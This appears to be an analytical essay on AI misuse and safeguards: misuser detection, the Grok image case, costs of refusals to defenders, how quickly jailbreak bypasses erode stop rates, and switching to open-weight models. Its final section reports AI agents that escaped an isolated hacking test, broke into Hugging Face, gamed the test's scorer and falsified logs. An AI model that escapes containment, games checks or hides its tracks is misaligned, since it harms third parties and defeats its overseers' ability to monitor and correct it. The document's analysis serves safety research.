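Some people who misuse AI make no visible effort to hide it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance-scam network, probably based in Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to write daily reports on how much money to take from each victim. In isolated cases, its workers asked for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) covers a group of accounts with apparent links to Chinese intelligence. At least one was registered with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. OpenAI (2025) connected another set of accounts to Russian-speaking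 criminals, who had posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel.

Other users took precautions but still got caught. One group that OpenAI banned hid its location and posed as a Hong Kong consultancy, but its members wrote to ChatGPT in the simplified characters used in mainland China and mostly worked mainland office hours. OpenAI's *Operation “ScopeCreep”* (2025) describes a malware developer who knew Windows well and showed some care about security but still lost the accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French-speaking thief who searched 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and keys left in their code, but exposed the address of one of his servers and several of his own access keys.

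A refusal that fails to stop an operation can still help expose it. In October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who has since become prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the same user asked it to polish a progress report on the campaign, which had evidently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The second request let OpenAI search for the campaign's posts, most of which hardly anyone had seen. According to the user, social media platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days, so the platforms' safeguards may have limited the harm more than ChatGPT's refusal did.

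Published cases don't show what share of misusers are as careless as the self-declared scammer. By October 2025 OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), but a network can be a large scam centre or a handful of accounts, so this count doesn't show how many people were involved. Anthropic says it picked its 2026 cases because they were notable and new, not typical. Careless users are probably overrepresented, since people who reveal a lot make better case studies.

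In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined a larger group of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each from 0 to 100 on the user's intent and skill, how much Anthropic's model Claude could contribute, and the actual or possible damage. The share scoring medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

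The rise does not mean that the users became more skilled. Technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, and so accounts for about 8% of its variation. Guru and colleagues found that low- and mid-skilled users were increasingly asking for help with live operations as well as with preparation. These adversaries may be as unskilled as before but do more harm per attempt. Better detection may also explain part of the rise. The study also included only accounts with enough detail to analyse, which again favours users who revealed a lot.

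About 84% of these users asked Claude for help evading defences, for example by disguising malicious code from security software. They took care to hide from their victims but left a full record with Anthropic. The same person can therefore be careful with one defender and careless with another, and a developer may be able to use its logs to catch people whom the victim's software would miss.

### Users who were never caught

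Ban counts, like arrest counts, leave out everyone who wasn't caught, so they can't show on their own what share of misusers a developer stops. A developer that bans 800 misusers has caught 89% of all misusers if it missed 100, but only 9% if it missed 8,000.

As with breach reports, the missing cases also distort the apparent mix of attackers. If a developer catches 90% of careless misusers and 30% of careful ones, and careful misusers make up 20% of those it bans, they make up about 43% of all misusers.

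Evidence from outside a developer could help estimate what share of misusers it catches. The accounts in OpenAI's phishing case overlapped with groups that two security firms had already described publicly. If outside investigators identified 50 misusers without the developer's help, and the developer had already banned 30 of them, its catch rate would be an estimated 60%. That estimate would be too high if the most careful users hide from both the developer and the investigators, but it would be better than counting bans alone.

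Even a high catch rate may prevent little harm if bans come late. In one of Anthropic's cases, criminals stole a company's access to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A late ban can still prevent a good deal of harm when misuse is repeated, since each request is another chance to detect it.

### Adding restrictions to Grok

In early 2026, the image generator in Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, provided something close to a before-and-after test. Users of the social network X could ask Grok to alter photographs that other people had posted there. According to The Decoder, a flood of sexualised images began on 31 December 2025, after Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Users soon found that Grok would also undress real women and children in images. The tool was free, took no skill to use, and posted the results publicly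 on X.

Estimates of the number of images differ, partly because they count different things. The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that Grok posted 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sampled 20,000 of about 4.6 million images and judged 12,995 to be sexualised, which implies about 3 million in total. It judged that 101 probably showed children, which implies about 23,000, or between 19,000 and 28,000 allowing for sampling error alone. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the 3 million estimate covers 11 days and does not separate altered photographs of real people from images of invented people.

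A separate count suggests a similar scale. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports that the researcher Genevieve Oh found Grok generated about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressing images an hour over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January. At that rate, it would generate about 1.8 million in 11 days.

X began restricting Grok's image tool on 8 January. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reports that users on X then needed a paid subscription to make or edit images, but the separate Grok app stayed free. X tightened the rules further the following week, after several governments had opened investigations.

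AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that around half of a sample of 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January showed people in minimal clothing, mostly women. By 13 and 14 January, the share had fallen below 10%.

These are shares, so the fall in the number of images showing minimal clothing depends on how the total changed. If Grok made as many images in total as before, the number showing minimal clothing fell by at least 80%. If the number of other images stayed the same, it fell by at least 89%. The subscription requirement probably reduced all kinds of images, which would make the fall even larger. But "minimal clothing" also includes harmless beach pictures, so none of these figures measures the share of abuse that was stopped.

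The restrictions may not explain the whole decline. Public anger and the threat of prosecution could have deterred people, and some may have tired of the joke. Others may have moved to Grok's own website and app, where AI Forensics found that users could still make far more explicit images than on X. The restrictions also did nothing about images already in circulation. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the campaign group's sample were still accessible on X.

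A comparison with other websites gives stronger evidence that small obstacles matter. Sites that undress people in photographs already existed, and TechSpot (2026) reports that the other leading ones together averaged 79 such images an hour. Grok made about 85 times as many. In 2023, forum members were selling these pictures for $1 each or $75 for 90. At the bulk price, 3 million pictures would have cost $2.5 million, and few of the people who made them for free would have paid for them at that rate.

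If everyone who used Grok this way had already wanted the images, the small effort of finding or paying for a specialist service had been preventing about 99% of the images. The 99% figure is an upper estimate, because Grok also created demand by publicizing the practice and turning it into a craze. The number of attempts seems to have depended mostly on how easy they were, so a control that only made them inconvenient could have prevented a lot of harm.

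### Whether criminals had much use for AI

When the University of Edinburgh announced the forum study's results in May 2026, it said that safeguards on the major chatbots were significantly reducing harm. In the same announcement, Ben Collier, one of the researchers, said that AI was not bringing cybercriminals real benefits in their work. If AI would have been of little use to them even without the safeguards, then the safeguards prevented little harm.

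Tools without safeguards offer a partial test of whether refusals were the main obstacle for criminals. Sellers on the forums advertised "Dark AI" services such as WormGPT, which they said would answer anything. If refusals had been the main obstacle, buyers should have done well with these services. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that they did, and many buyers complained that the code did not work. People claiming to have built one such service admitted that it was only an unrestricted chatbot, no better than a jailbroken ChatGPT. This evidence favours the explanation that criminals had little use for AI.

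However, the unrestricted tools were also weaker than the best commercial models. Their failure shows that a weak model without safeguards was not much help, but a strong one might have been. Forum members kept looking for jailbreaks for the mainstream models, so they evidently expected some benefit, though they may also have been curious or wanted to impress one another.

How much safety comes from safeguards that stop only careless adversaries probably depends on the type of harm. Beginner hackers already had scripts that worked, so AI added little, with or without safeguards. AI did nearly all the work of making fake nude images, and people made far more of them when Grok made it easy. Safeguards matter more for these images because the model supplies most of what the user lacks.

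What the records show may also differ by year. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* reports OpenAI's view in late 2025 that most bad actors were using AI to speed up old methods, without gaining new abilities. This agrees with the forum study. But in November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described attackers using malware that calls on AI to change its behaviour while running. Six months later, the 2026 edition described attackers moving from early experiments with AI to using it on an industrial scale. Google also reported that an attacker had a working exploit for an undisclosed software flaw. Google believed AI had helped develop the exploit, the first such case it knew of. The attacker had planned to use the exploit widely, and Google may have prevented this by finding it first.

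Anthropic's September 2026 report says that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. It describes people working alone who attacked many victims in campaigns that would have needed several specialists a year earlier. Hughes and colleagues warn that security companies have an incentive to present small experiments as major threats, and Anthropic says its cases are unusual. Even so, the cases show that AI could supply skills that beginners on forums had failed to get from it in 2025.

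The same safeguard becomes more valuable as the model behind it improves. Suppose 1,000 beginners each have a 1% chance of success without AI and a 1.5% chance with an unprotected model. A safeguard that removes 90% of that increase prevents 4.5 successful attacks on average. If a better model raises the chance to 6%, the same safeguard prevents 45. The small amount of AI-enabled crime on the forums in 2025 is therefore not a reason to remove safeguards from later models.

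It also doesn't show that safeguards on later models are working. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, and says that safeguards greatly reduce Mythos's ability to help with harmful cyber tasks. But the attackers in its report did serious damage with the company's less capable models, so they may not have needed to try the better-protected ones. Anthropic may also have missed other attackers who did try them.

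### What refusals cost honest users

Refusals are a particular problem in computer security because defenders and attackers ask for many of the same things. A company testing its own network may need code that exploits a flaw, or a disguised program to check whether its security software detects it. If a model refuses, the defender loses time, and the flaw may stay unfixed for longer.

Even an accurate filter can block more honest requests than harmful ones. Suppose that one in 1,000 security requests comes from someone intending harm, and that a filter blocks 90% of harmful requests and 1% of honest ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it blocks 90 harmful ones and 999 honest ones. The filter is then worth having only if blocking one harmful request prevents more harm than refusing about 11 honest ones causes. If one request in 20 were harmful, the same filter would block 4,500 harmful requests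 and 950 honest ones. A developer therefore needs to know what share of users are honest, as well as the mix of attackers.

OpenAI says people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it to run them. A filter that refused to discuss anything resembling a scam message could therefore turn away up to three potential victims for every scammer. It is better to refuse to write scam messages but help people recognise them, although scammers can use that help to make their messages more convincing.

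Refusals can also affect honest people more than criminals. A criminal who is refused can use a stolen account or a less restricted model, while a company's security team may have only the tools the company has approved. A safeguard that delays attackers by a day and defenders by a week could make things worse overall, even if it stops a fair share of misuse attempts.

Checking who is asking can reduce this burden on defenders. On its most capable models, Anthropic blocks clearly prohibited requests, such as those to develop ransomware, as they arrive. It sends riskier requests that could help either attackers or defenders through a Cyber Verification Program, which lets defenders continue their work. This should help established security companies most. A volunteer maintaining free software, or a small firm dealing with its first break-in, may lack the paperwork and time to apply.

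Such checks can also admit the wrong people. One extortionist in Anthropic's report claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two of the companies he had broken into, a record that would have made him look like a defender.

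## Adjusting for the few who do most harm and for bypasses that spread

A safeguard's measured stop rate can overstate how much harm it prevents, because a few attackers may do most of the harm and be the ones it fails to stop. The rate may also fall each month as people learn a bypass or find another tool. An estimate of the harm prevented needs to correct for both.

### How unequal the losses are

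Victims reported about 880,000 internet crimes to the FBI in 2023, with losses of $12.5 billion. Two types of fraud, fake investments and emails that trick businesses into sending money, made up 7% of complaints but 60% of losses. US officials estimated that a single attack, the destructive NotPetya software that Russian military hackers released in 2017, did more than $10 billion of damage worldwide. Victims reported about $1.4 billion in total losses to the FBI that year, though this figure covers mainly direct losses in the United States.

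People who cause large losses may have little technical skill. Manheim's *Security Complacency Meets Frontier AI* puts the losses reported to the FBI at close to $20 billion a year and notes that only a small fraction involves hacking. Most of the rest comes from scams. Someone who talks a company into transferring $100,000 may be patient and persuasive but no better than other criminals at getting past a login check. Adjusting for the few who do most harm therefore requires sorting harm by the attacker's ability to beat the safeguard in question, and the FBI's figures do not show that ability.

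Deaths from terrorism are also very unequal. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, almost six times as many as the next deadliest attack in a worldwide record covering 1968 to 2007. Aaron Clauset and Ryan Woodard analysed that record and found that attacks killing at least ten people roughly follow a power law with an exponent of 2.4. On such a curve, the share of these attacks that kill x people or more is

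(x / 10)^(−1.4)

and the deadliest fraction P of attacks accounts for this share of the deaths:

P^(0.4/1.4)

The deadliest 1% of these attacks would then cause 27% of the deaths, and the deadliest 10% would cause 52%. A safeguard that stopped every attack except the deadliest 10% would still leave more than half of the deaths. These shares are sensitive to the exponent. The deadliest 1% would cause 35% of the deaths at an exponent of 2.3 and 22% at 2.5.

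An estimate of average harm from a short record will usually be too low. On the same curve, only about one attack in 630 kills 1,000 people or more, but attacks of that size cause 16% of the deaths. A record of 200 attacks has a 27% chance of including one. Estimates based on recent cases should therefore include an allowance for events larger than any in the record.

### How competent terrorist plotters are

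Safeguards that stop only careless people could still help against terrorism, because some deadly attacks were badly executed. *How Terrorists Learn*, from the US National Institute of Justice, covers research by the political scientist Michael Kenney on the 2004 Madrid train bombings, which killed about 190 people, and the 2005 London bombings, which killed 52. Kenney found basic mistakes in the planning and execution of both. Terrorists got traffic fines, acted suspiciously when police questioned them and travelled together on missions. He also points out that suicide attacks prevent people from gaining experience.

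Familiarity with the country made up for some of these weaknesses. According to NIJ's *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy*, the London bombers had grown up in Britain and knew how to move around and get what they needed without attracting police attention. Two had trained in Pakistan, but the training only added to what they already knew. According to NIJ, manuals and camps can pass on technical instructions, but much practical know-how comes only from experience. RANE (2006) noticed the same gap in online jihadist manuals, which listed the information to collect about a target but did not teach readers to collect it unnoticed. It suggested that poor fieldcraft had harmed these groups at least as much as infiltration by intelligence services.

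John Mueller and Mark Stewart reached a similar view of Islamist plots in the United States after 2001. They drew on about 50 case studies, whose writers mostly described the plotters in words such as "incompetent" and "amateurish". An informer or undercover officer was involved in almost half of the cases. Some of those plotters might not have got as far without this help, so counting every arrest as a prevented attack would exaggerate what the police achieved.

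Kenney's two examples both succeeded, so they cannot show how often mistakes lead to failure. The American plots have the opposite problem, because most of them failed. Combining plots with completed attacks would give an estimate of the share that are stopped, probably a better one than for computer intrusions, because bombings rarely go unnoticed. The estimate would still leave out plots that people quietly abandoned.

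The Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo is the best-known exception to the pattern of incompetent attackers. It had hundreds of millions of dollars and members with postgraduate scientific training, and it released the nerve agent sarin in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo underground in 1995. The Tokyo attack killed 13 people and injured thousands, but the group's attempts to use biological weapons killed nobody.

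Aum also made mistakes. Neighbours complained about fumes from its compound, and by late 1994 police had found chemical traces of sarin nearby, but they did not raid the site before the Tokyo attack. After a newspaper reported the traces in January 1995, Aum destroyed its stock, and the sarin it later made in a hurry for Tokyo was impure. Exposure did not stop the attack, but it may have saved many lives, and a quicker response might have prevented the attack.

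### Who gains most from AI help

Aum would have had the people and money to get around an AI model's refusals. Many of the plotters in Mueller and Stewart's cases would have struggled to do much damage even if a model had answered all their questions. Refusals that stop only careless people could therefore appear to protect mainly against those who were never very dangerous.

The usual reply is that a safeguard on an AI model only has to remove the harm that the model adds. On this view, most of the uplift goes to novices, because skilled people could already do most of the work. Clymer and colleagues assume a version of this in their example, where experts have tested the model and judged that it can push risk above the limit only by helping novices. They offer no measurements to support this assumption.

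A calculation shows how much the reply can change the answer. Suppose 900 novices and 10 skilled attackers each make one attempt.

| | Novices | Skilled attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Harm if an attempt succeeds | 100 | 10,000 |
| Chance of success without AI | 1% | 50% |
| Chance with an unprotected model | 6% | 52% |
| Total harm without AI | 900 | 50,000 |
| Harm that AI adds | 4,500 | 2,000 |

Without AI, the skilled attackers do 98% of the harm, but they account for only 31% of the harm AI adds. A safeguard that blocks AI help for 90% of novices and no skilled attackers removes 62% of the added harm. If AI raised the skilled attackers' chance of success to 70% instead of 52%, the same safeguard would remove only 17%. The reply therefore holds only if AI raises the skilled attackers' chance of success by no more than a few percentage points, because each point adds so much harm.

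The reply works well for sexualised images of real people, as the Grok case suggests, because no small group of experts causes most of the harm. AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*, written in March 2024, judged that freely available models added substantial risk from such images but little from automated discovery of software flaws. Later models have made the judgement about software flaws out of date.

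Neither argument shows that refusals are especially valuable against bombings and shootings. The London bombers relied on training and local knowledge that a chatbot could not easily have replaced. Police work and controls on dangerous materials address more of the risk than refusals do.

Biological weapons are a harder case. AI Snake Oil argued in 2024 that the relevant information was already online and that the main obstacles were practical ones, such as getting materials and doing laboratory work. If so, a novice might fail even with a very good adviser. But Aum's scientists failed too, so even skilled people had a lot of room to benefit from more help. A group like Aum could gain more from a capable model than a novice with no laboratory. A safeguard that stopped only novices would then miss much of the uplift, as well as the people most likely to kill on a large scale.

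The evidence on cybercrime from 2023 to 2025 counts against the reply, because the forum study found that people who could already program gained the most. AI saved them time, which could let them carry out more attacks even if each was no more likely to succeed. If the ten skilled attackers in the example used AI to make 20 attempts, each with a 52% chance of success, they would add 54,000 units of harm. The safeguard against novices would then remove only 7% of the added harm.

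### When users no longer need the skill

Newer models can carry out much more of an attack by themselves. In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (July 2026), Schneier argued that computers have separated the ability to do something from the skill it used to require, and that AI is widening the gap. In 1998, members of the hacker group L0pht, who understood the systems they were talking about, told a US Senate committee that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. Later, "script kiddies" could attack computers with programs other people had written, and each improvement in those programs increased the number of possible attackers. Schneier expects AI models to spread from person to person in the same way.

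He also thinks that long training protects the public by giving people a professional code of ethics. Doctors know how to poison people but rarely do it. Someone who gets the same ability from a machine has not had that training. Aum's scientists show that education does not always prevent mass murder, but Schneier's argument holds as long as education usually makes people less likely to cause harm. Years of study may also screen out impulsive people and give graduates a career to lose.

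Even a few newly capable attackers could greatly increase total harm. In the more serious version of the earlier worked example, the control removes 10% of the harm. Suppose nine of the 900 careless attackers get a tool that lets them evade the control and do 1,000 units of harm each, the same as each skilled attacker. Total harm rises from 11,800 units to about 20,800, and the control removes less than 6% of it. Keeping the tool from those nine people would prevent about 9,000 units of harm, nearly eight times what the control prevents.

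A tool that gives someone technical ability may not make them careful. They could still run a sophisticated attack from an account in their own name, or boast about it afterwards. Controls that expose attackers may therefore keep more of their value than controls that rely on attackers not knowing how to get in. This advantage will shrink if models also become good at catching users' mistakes.

### Targets that nobody used to attack

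Making attacks easier also threatens people who never had much protection. Manheim calls some targets "secure by apathy", meaning that they have escaped harm because nobody tried to exploit them. For example, attackers left unrepaired email servers and internet-connected household devices alone because hacking them took too much effort for what they offered, and richer or easier targets were available. Manheim expects AI to remove much of this protection by automating the work, and argues that even a success rate of a couple of per cent could overwhelm the people who respond to attacks.

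This follows from the economics that Florêncio and Herley described. In the earlier example, a thief who spent $1 researching each person's pets lost an average of 50 cents per person. If AI cut the research cost to 10 cents, the thief would make an average profit of 40 cents per person. The attack would then be worth carrying out against a million people, even though their passwords were no weaker than before.

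A test that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in December 2026 suggests how far costs may fall. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The network had stronger controls than an earlier one and no deliberately planted way to break in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra.

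These costs are for a network unlike a typical company's. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that it had no security staff watching it, no cloud systems and no real users. A setup error also gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI had intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold. The $168 is therefore closer to the cost of taking over a network after getting inside. By Verizon's figures, buying a foothold through an ordinary account costs about $700, which would bring the total to about $870. That is still much less than the average ransom return of roughly $12,600 estimated earlier, though a real attack would fail more often and have other costs.

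AISI also ran the test with the models' cyber safeguards switched off. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards on riskier cybersecurity requests and extra vetting for people who want broader access. Someone with no hacking skill now has to get past those controls, whereas a few years ago they would have had to learn how to attack a network. Refusals and identity checks now provide some of the protection that used to come from lack of skill.

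Cyberattacks in Britain increased late in 2026. In September, Martin wrote that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). In November, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that AI could find and exploit weaknesses that organisations had long tolerated (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months*). By 24 November, the NCSC had observed "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). None of the weaknesses that the attackers exploited were new, which fits Manheim's argument.

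The NCSC also said that ordinary good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. Basic controls may therefore become more worthwhile as attacks increase. Suppose a control costs $1,000 a year and prevents 60% of attacks on a small firm, and each attack has an expected cost of $500. The control isn't worth buying at one attack a year, when it saves $300, but it is at ten, when it saves $3,000. The firm may still suffer more harm than before, because an average of four attacks a year get through instead of 0.4.

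For now, the AI tools in these attacks are also noisy enough to detect easily. Attackers who rely on the tools may not know how much evidence they leave. The NCSC warns that future tools may be stealthier, so defenders should not assume that current detection rates will last.

### Moving to another model

If one model refuses a request, the user can try another. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two open-weight models with closed ones, which people can use only through their developers. The better of the two, GLM-5.2, was released in June 2026. On short tasks, it matched closed models released four months earlier, and on simulated networks, it matched one released nearly seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

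Switching can also save money. On tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. Safeguards caused little difficulty. The other open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused, but AISI got past these refusals by repeating the request a few times. The NCSC likewise attributes part of the low cost of recent attacks to cheap open models and to people who illegally resell access to commercial ones.

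Schneier goes further and says that small open models, especially in groups, are just as good as the leading commercial ones. AISI's results do not support this, at least for single models on cyber tasks. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks leading models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a user who switches to an open-weight model four to seven months behind can complete tasks about a third to just over half as long. The real difference could be larger, because later closed models advanced faster than AISI had projected, and AISI does not know whether open-weight models will repeat those advances.

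The gap between the release of a leading model and that of an equally capable open-weight model limits how long the leading model's safeguards can be useful. Suppose misuse of the leading model would do 100 units of harm a month without safeguards, and the safeguards prevent 80% of it. If the open-weight model appears after four months and every blocked user switches to it, the safeguards prevent 320 units in total. If it appears after seven months, they prevent 560. Without a substitute, they would prevent 960 units in a year.

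Schneier thinks that having commercial models report malicious users could give defenders "a few months at best". Even a few months can help if defenders use them to repair software, and each new generation of models offers another such period. The NCSC's head said in November that the project maintaining Linux, a widely used operating system, had repaired more than 1,000 flaws in one month. But once a capability reaches open-weight models, it remains available to everyone, so developers cannot make up for a missed period by adding safeguards later.

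Controls outside the model do not lose their value in this way. AI Snake Oil recommends defending the places where attackers use a model's output, for example by scanning incoming email. A phishing message can look like any other email, so the model writing it may be unable to detect that the link is malicious. The scanner can check the link regardless of which model wrote the message. Clymer and colleagues treat such measures separately from safeguards on the model because the measures reduce the damage or the chance of success rather than lengthen the time evasion takes.

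### How quickly a stop rate can fall

People who stay with the same model may learn to get past its safeguards. If a control starts by blocking a share s₀ of attempts, and a fraction b of the people it still blocks learn a bypass each month, the share it blocks after t months is

s₀ × (1 − b)^t

If a control blocks 80% at launch and a fifth of the users it still blocks learn the bypass each month, it blocks 21% after six months. Its stop rate averages 31% over the first year, measured at the start of each month. A developer that assumed 80% for the whole year would overstate the protection more than twofold.

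Repairs can prevent most of this decline. Suppose that each month they also stop a share r of the people who had learned a bypass. The stop rate then settles at

s₀ × r / (r + b)

| Months after launch | No repairs | Repairs stop 20% of bypass users a month | Repairs stop 50% a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 64% | 64% | 64% |
| 3 | 41% | 49% | 58% |
| 6 | 21% | 42% | 57% |
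| 12 | 5% | 40% | 57% |

The repair rates are hypothetical. Forum members complained that jailbreaks lasted only days, which suggests that repairs can be fast. FAR.AI's tests show that finding new jailbreaks takes much more effort on some models than on others. Open-weight models belong in the column without repairs.

Carelessness can also slow the decline, because some blocked users will never look for a bypass. The formula assumes that all of them are equally likely to learn it. Suppose instead that half of the blocked users never learn it and the other half do so at 40% a month. A fifth of blocked users learn it in the first month, as before, but after six months the control blocks 42% of attempts instead of 21%, and that share never falls below 40%. This advantage disappears if somebody builds the bypass into a tool that careless people already use.

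Fixing a bypass cannot take back answers that users have already received, so it does little where one answer is enough to do the harm. The harm-weighted value may also fall faster than the stop rate, because the people who do the most damage may be among the first to learn a bypass.

### A sudden bypass

Clymer and colleagues consider a more abrupt failure, in which someone publishes a universal jailbreak. Such a jailbreak automatically turns any refused request into one the model answers fully. In their simulation, people start harmful projects at random times and the safeguards stop working on a chosen date. They ran the simulation many times and recorded how the rate of successful projects changed.

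In the example, risk rose quickly after the jailbreak appeared but took three months to cross the developer's limit, because these projects take a long time. People who begin after the jailbreak still have work to do, while those already partway through speed up. The developer promises to respond within one month of seeing that risk is heading above the limit, so it would have about two months to notice the problem.

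Much of the developer's plan is to find bypasses before they spread. The developer pays people who report jailbreaks, buys jailbreaks on black markets when the price falls to what a novice might pay, and has testers look for them on social media. These measures could lower the share of users who learn a bypass each month and speed up repairs, but nobody has measured how well the whole plan would work.

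The three months depend on example values that Clymer and colleagues chose, and on the jailbreak not changing how many people try. A widely publicised jailbreak could attract many more people. If attempts doubled, the risk would reach the limit sooner, and the month allowed for a response might be too long. Clymer and colleagues also say that a month would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days. An AI system that can take over a company network in 15 hours may leave much less time to respond than there is in this simulation.

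## What slips AI systems have made so far

The adversaries considered so far have been people, some of them using AI. AI systems also break rules without being asked to, usually while working on a task someone gave them. Most known cases involve agents, which are AI models that work through long tasks by running commands, writing code and using the internet. Developers oversee agents with logs, alerts and other AI models. Some of these safeguards may be weak, so it helps to know what has exposed agents in the past, how long that took and whether the agents tried to hide.

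*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR first compiled the list for a report on February and March 2026. In 25 of the cases, the agent both overstepped its task and showed some deception. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring, if applied, could have caught every case.

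### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to attack a program through one particular flaw. OpenAI had switched off some of the models' usual safeguards and meant to keep the agents separate and off the internet. But about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared internal service. Some got online, and about 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95% of the agents ran an unreleased research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

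Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) pieced much of this together over six days at OpenAI's offices for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They had about 1,300 logs, including the agents' written reasoning, and concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how ExploitGym's scorer worked so that they could fool it. Hugging Face, which had reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions, said in a technical report that it believed the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things* (thezvi) quotes the report at length. The two explanations overlap, but the agents' own reasoning is stronger evidence of motive than a list of their actions.

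OpenAI had several warnings before the break-in. The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet; around this time, an internal team notices them doing so and exchanging messages |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run, which they allow to continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken over the shared service |
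| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests on a rebuilt service |
| 8 July | Agents get online again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which then shuts them out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | An alert reveals agents' activity in OpenAI's own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face attack |

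An internal team had therefore seen agents misusing the service almost eight weeks before OpenAI understood what they had done to Hugging Face. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. It connected the attack to its own agents three days later, after finding Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Michael Dalton, an OpenAI security engineer, said staff had not realised the models had broken out a second time until Hugging Face's disclosure.

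The victim, Hugging Face, was much faster. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that an AI system sorting through its security alerts flagged the attack, and the company shut the agents out on the third day. It then tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands, so it used an open-weight model instead. thezvi partly blames Hugging Face for this difficulty, because it could have applied earlier to the programmes that give vetted defenders wider access.

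OpenAI says its new monitoring of written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI expanded this monitoring after it knew what to look for. Staff also let the tests continue or resume after alerts on 27 June and 5 July, so an earlier alert would have helped only if they had acted on it.

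### Whom the agents were hiding from

The agents did try to conceal their cheating, but mainly from the scorer. Within hours they worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without solving it. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their logs and disqualify them for this. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have received a perfect score by just handing in the answers.

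At least 20% of the agents whose logs Wijk and colleagues examined showed a clear interest in tampering with those logs. At least 96 of them, about 7%, succeeded in falsifying some entries. All the falsified entries that the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot. The agents did not alter their written reasoning, although it described their plans. Many of the people Anthropic banned for cyber misuse similarly hid some evidence of what they were doing but not the rest.

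The investigators, too, may have missed falsified entries that were harder to spot. The three of them had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found that it made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

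The agents' mistake about the scorer also made the outcome worse. Had they known that nobody would check, they would probably have handed in their answers, and the main damage would have been some meaningless test scores. Instead, they looked for ways to defeat the imaginary check, which led them to Hugging Face. In the harm formula, this is displacement with d greater than 1, because the harm moved elsewhere was larger than the harm the supposed safeguard prevented.

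### Other cases that outsiders noticed

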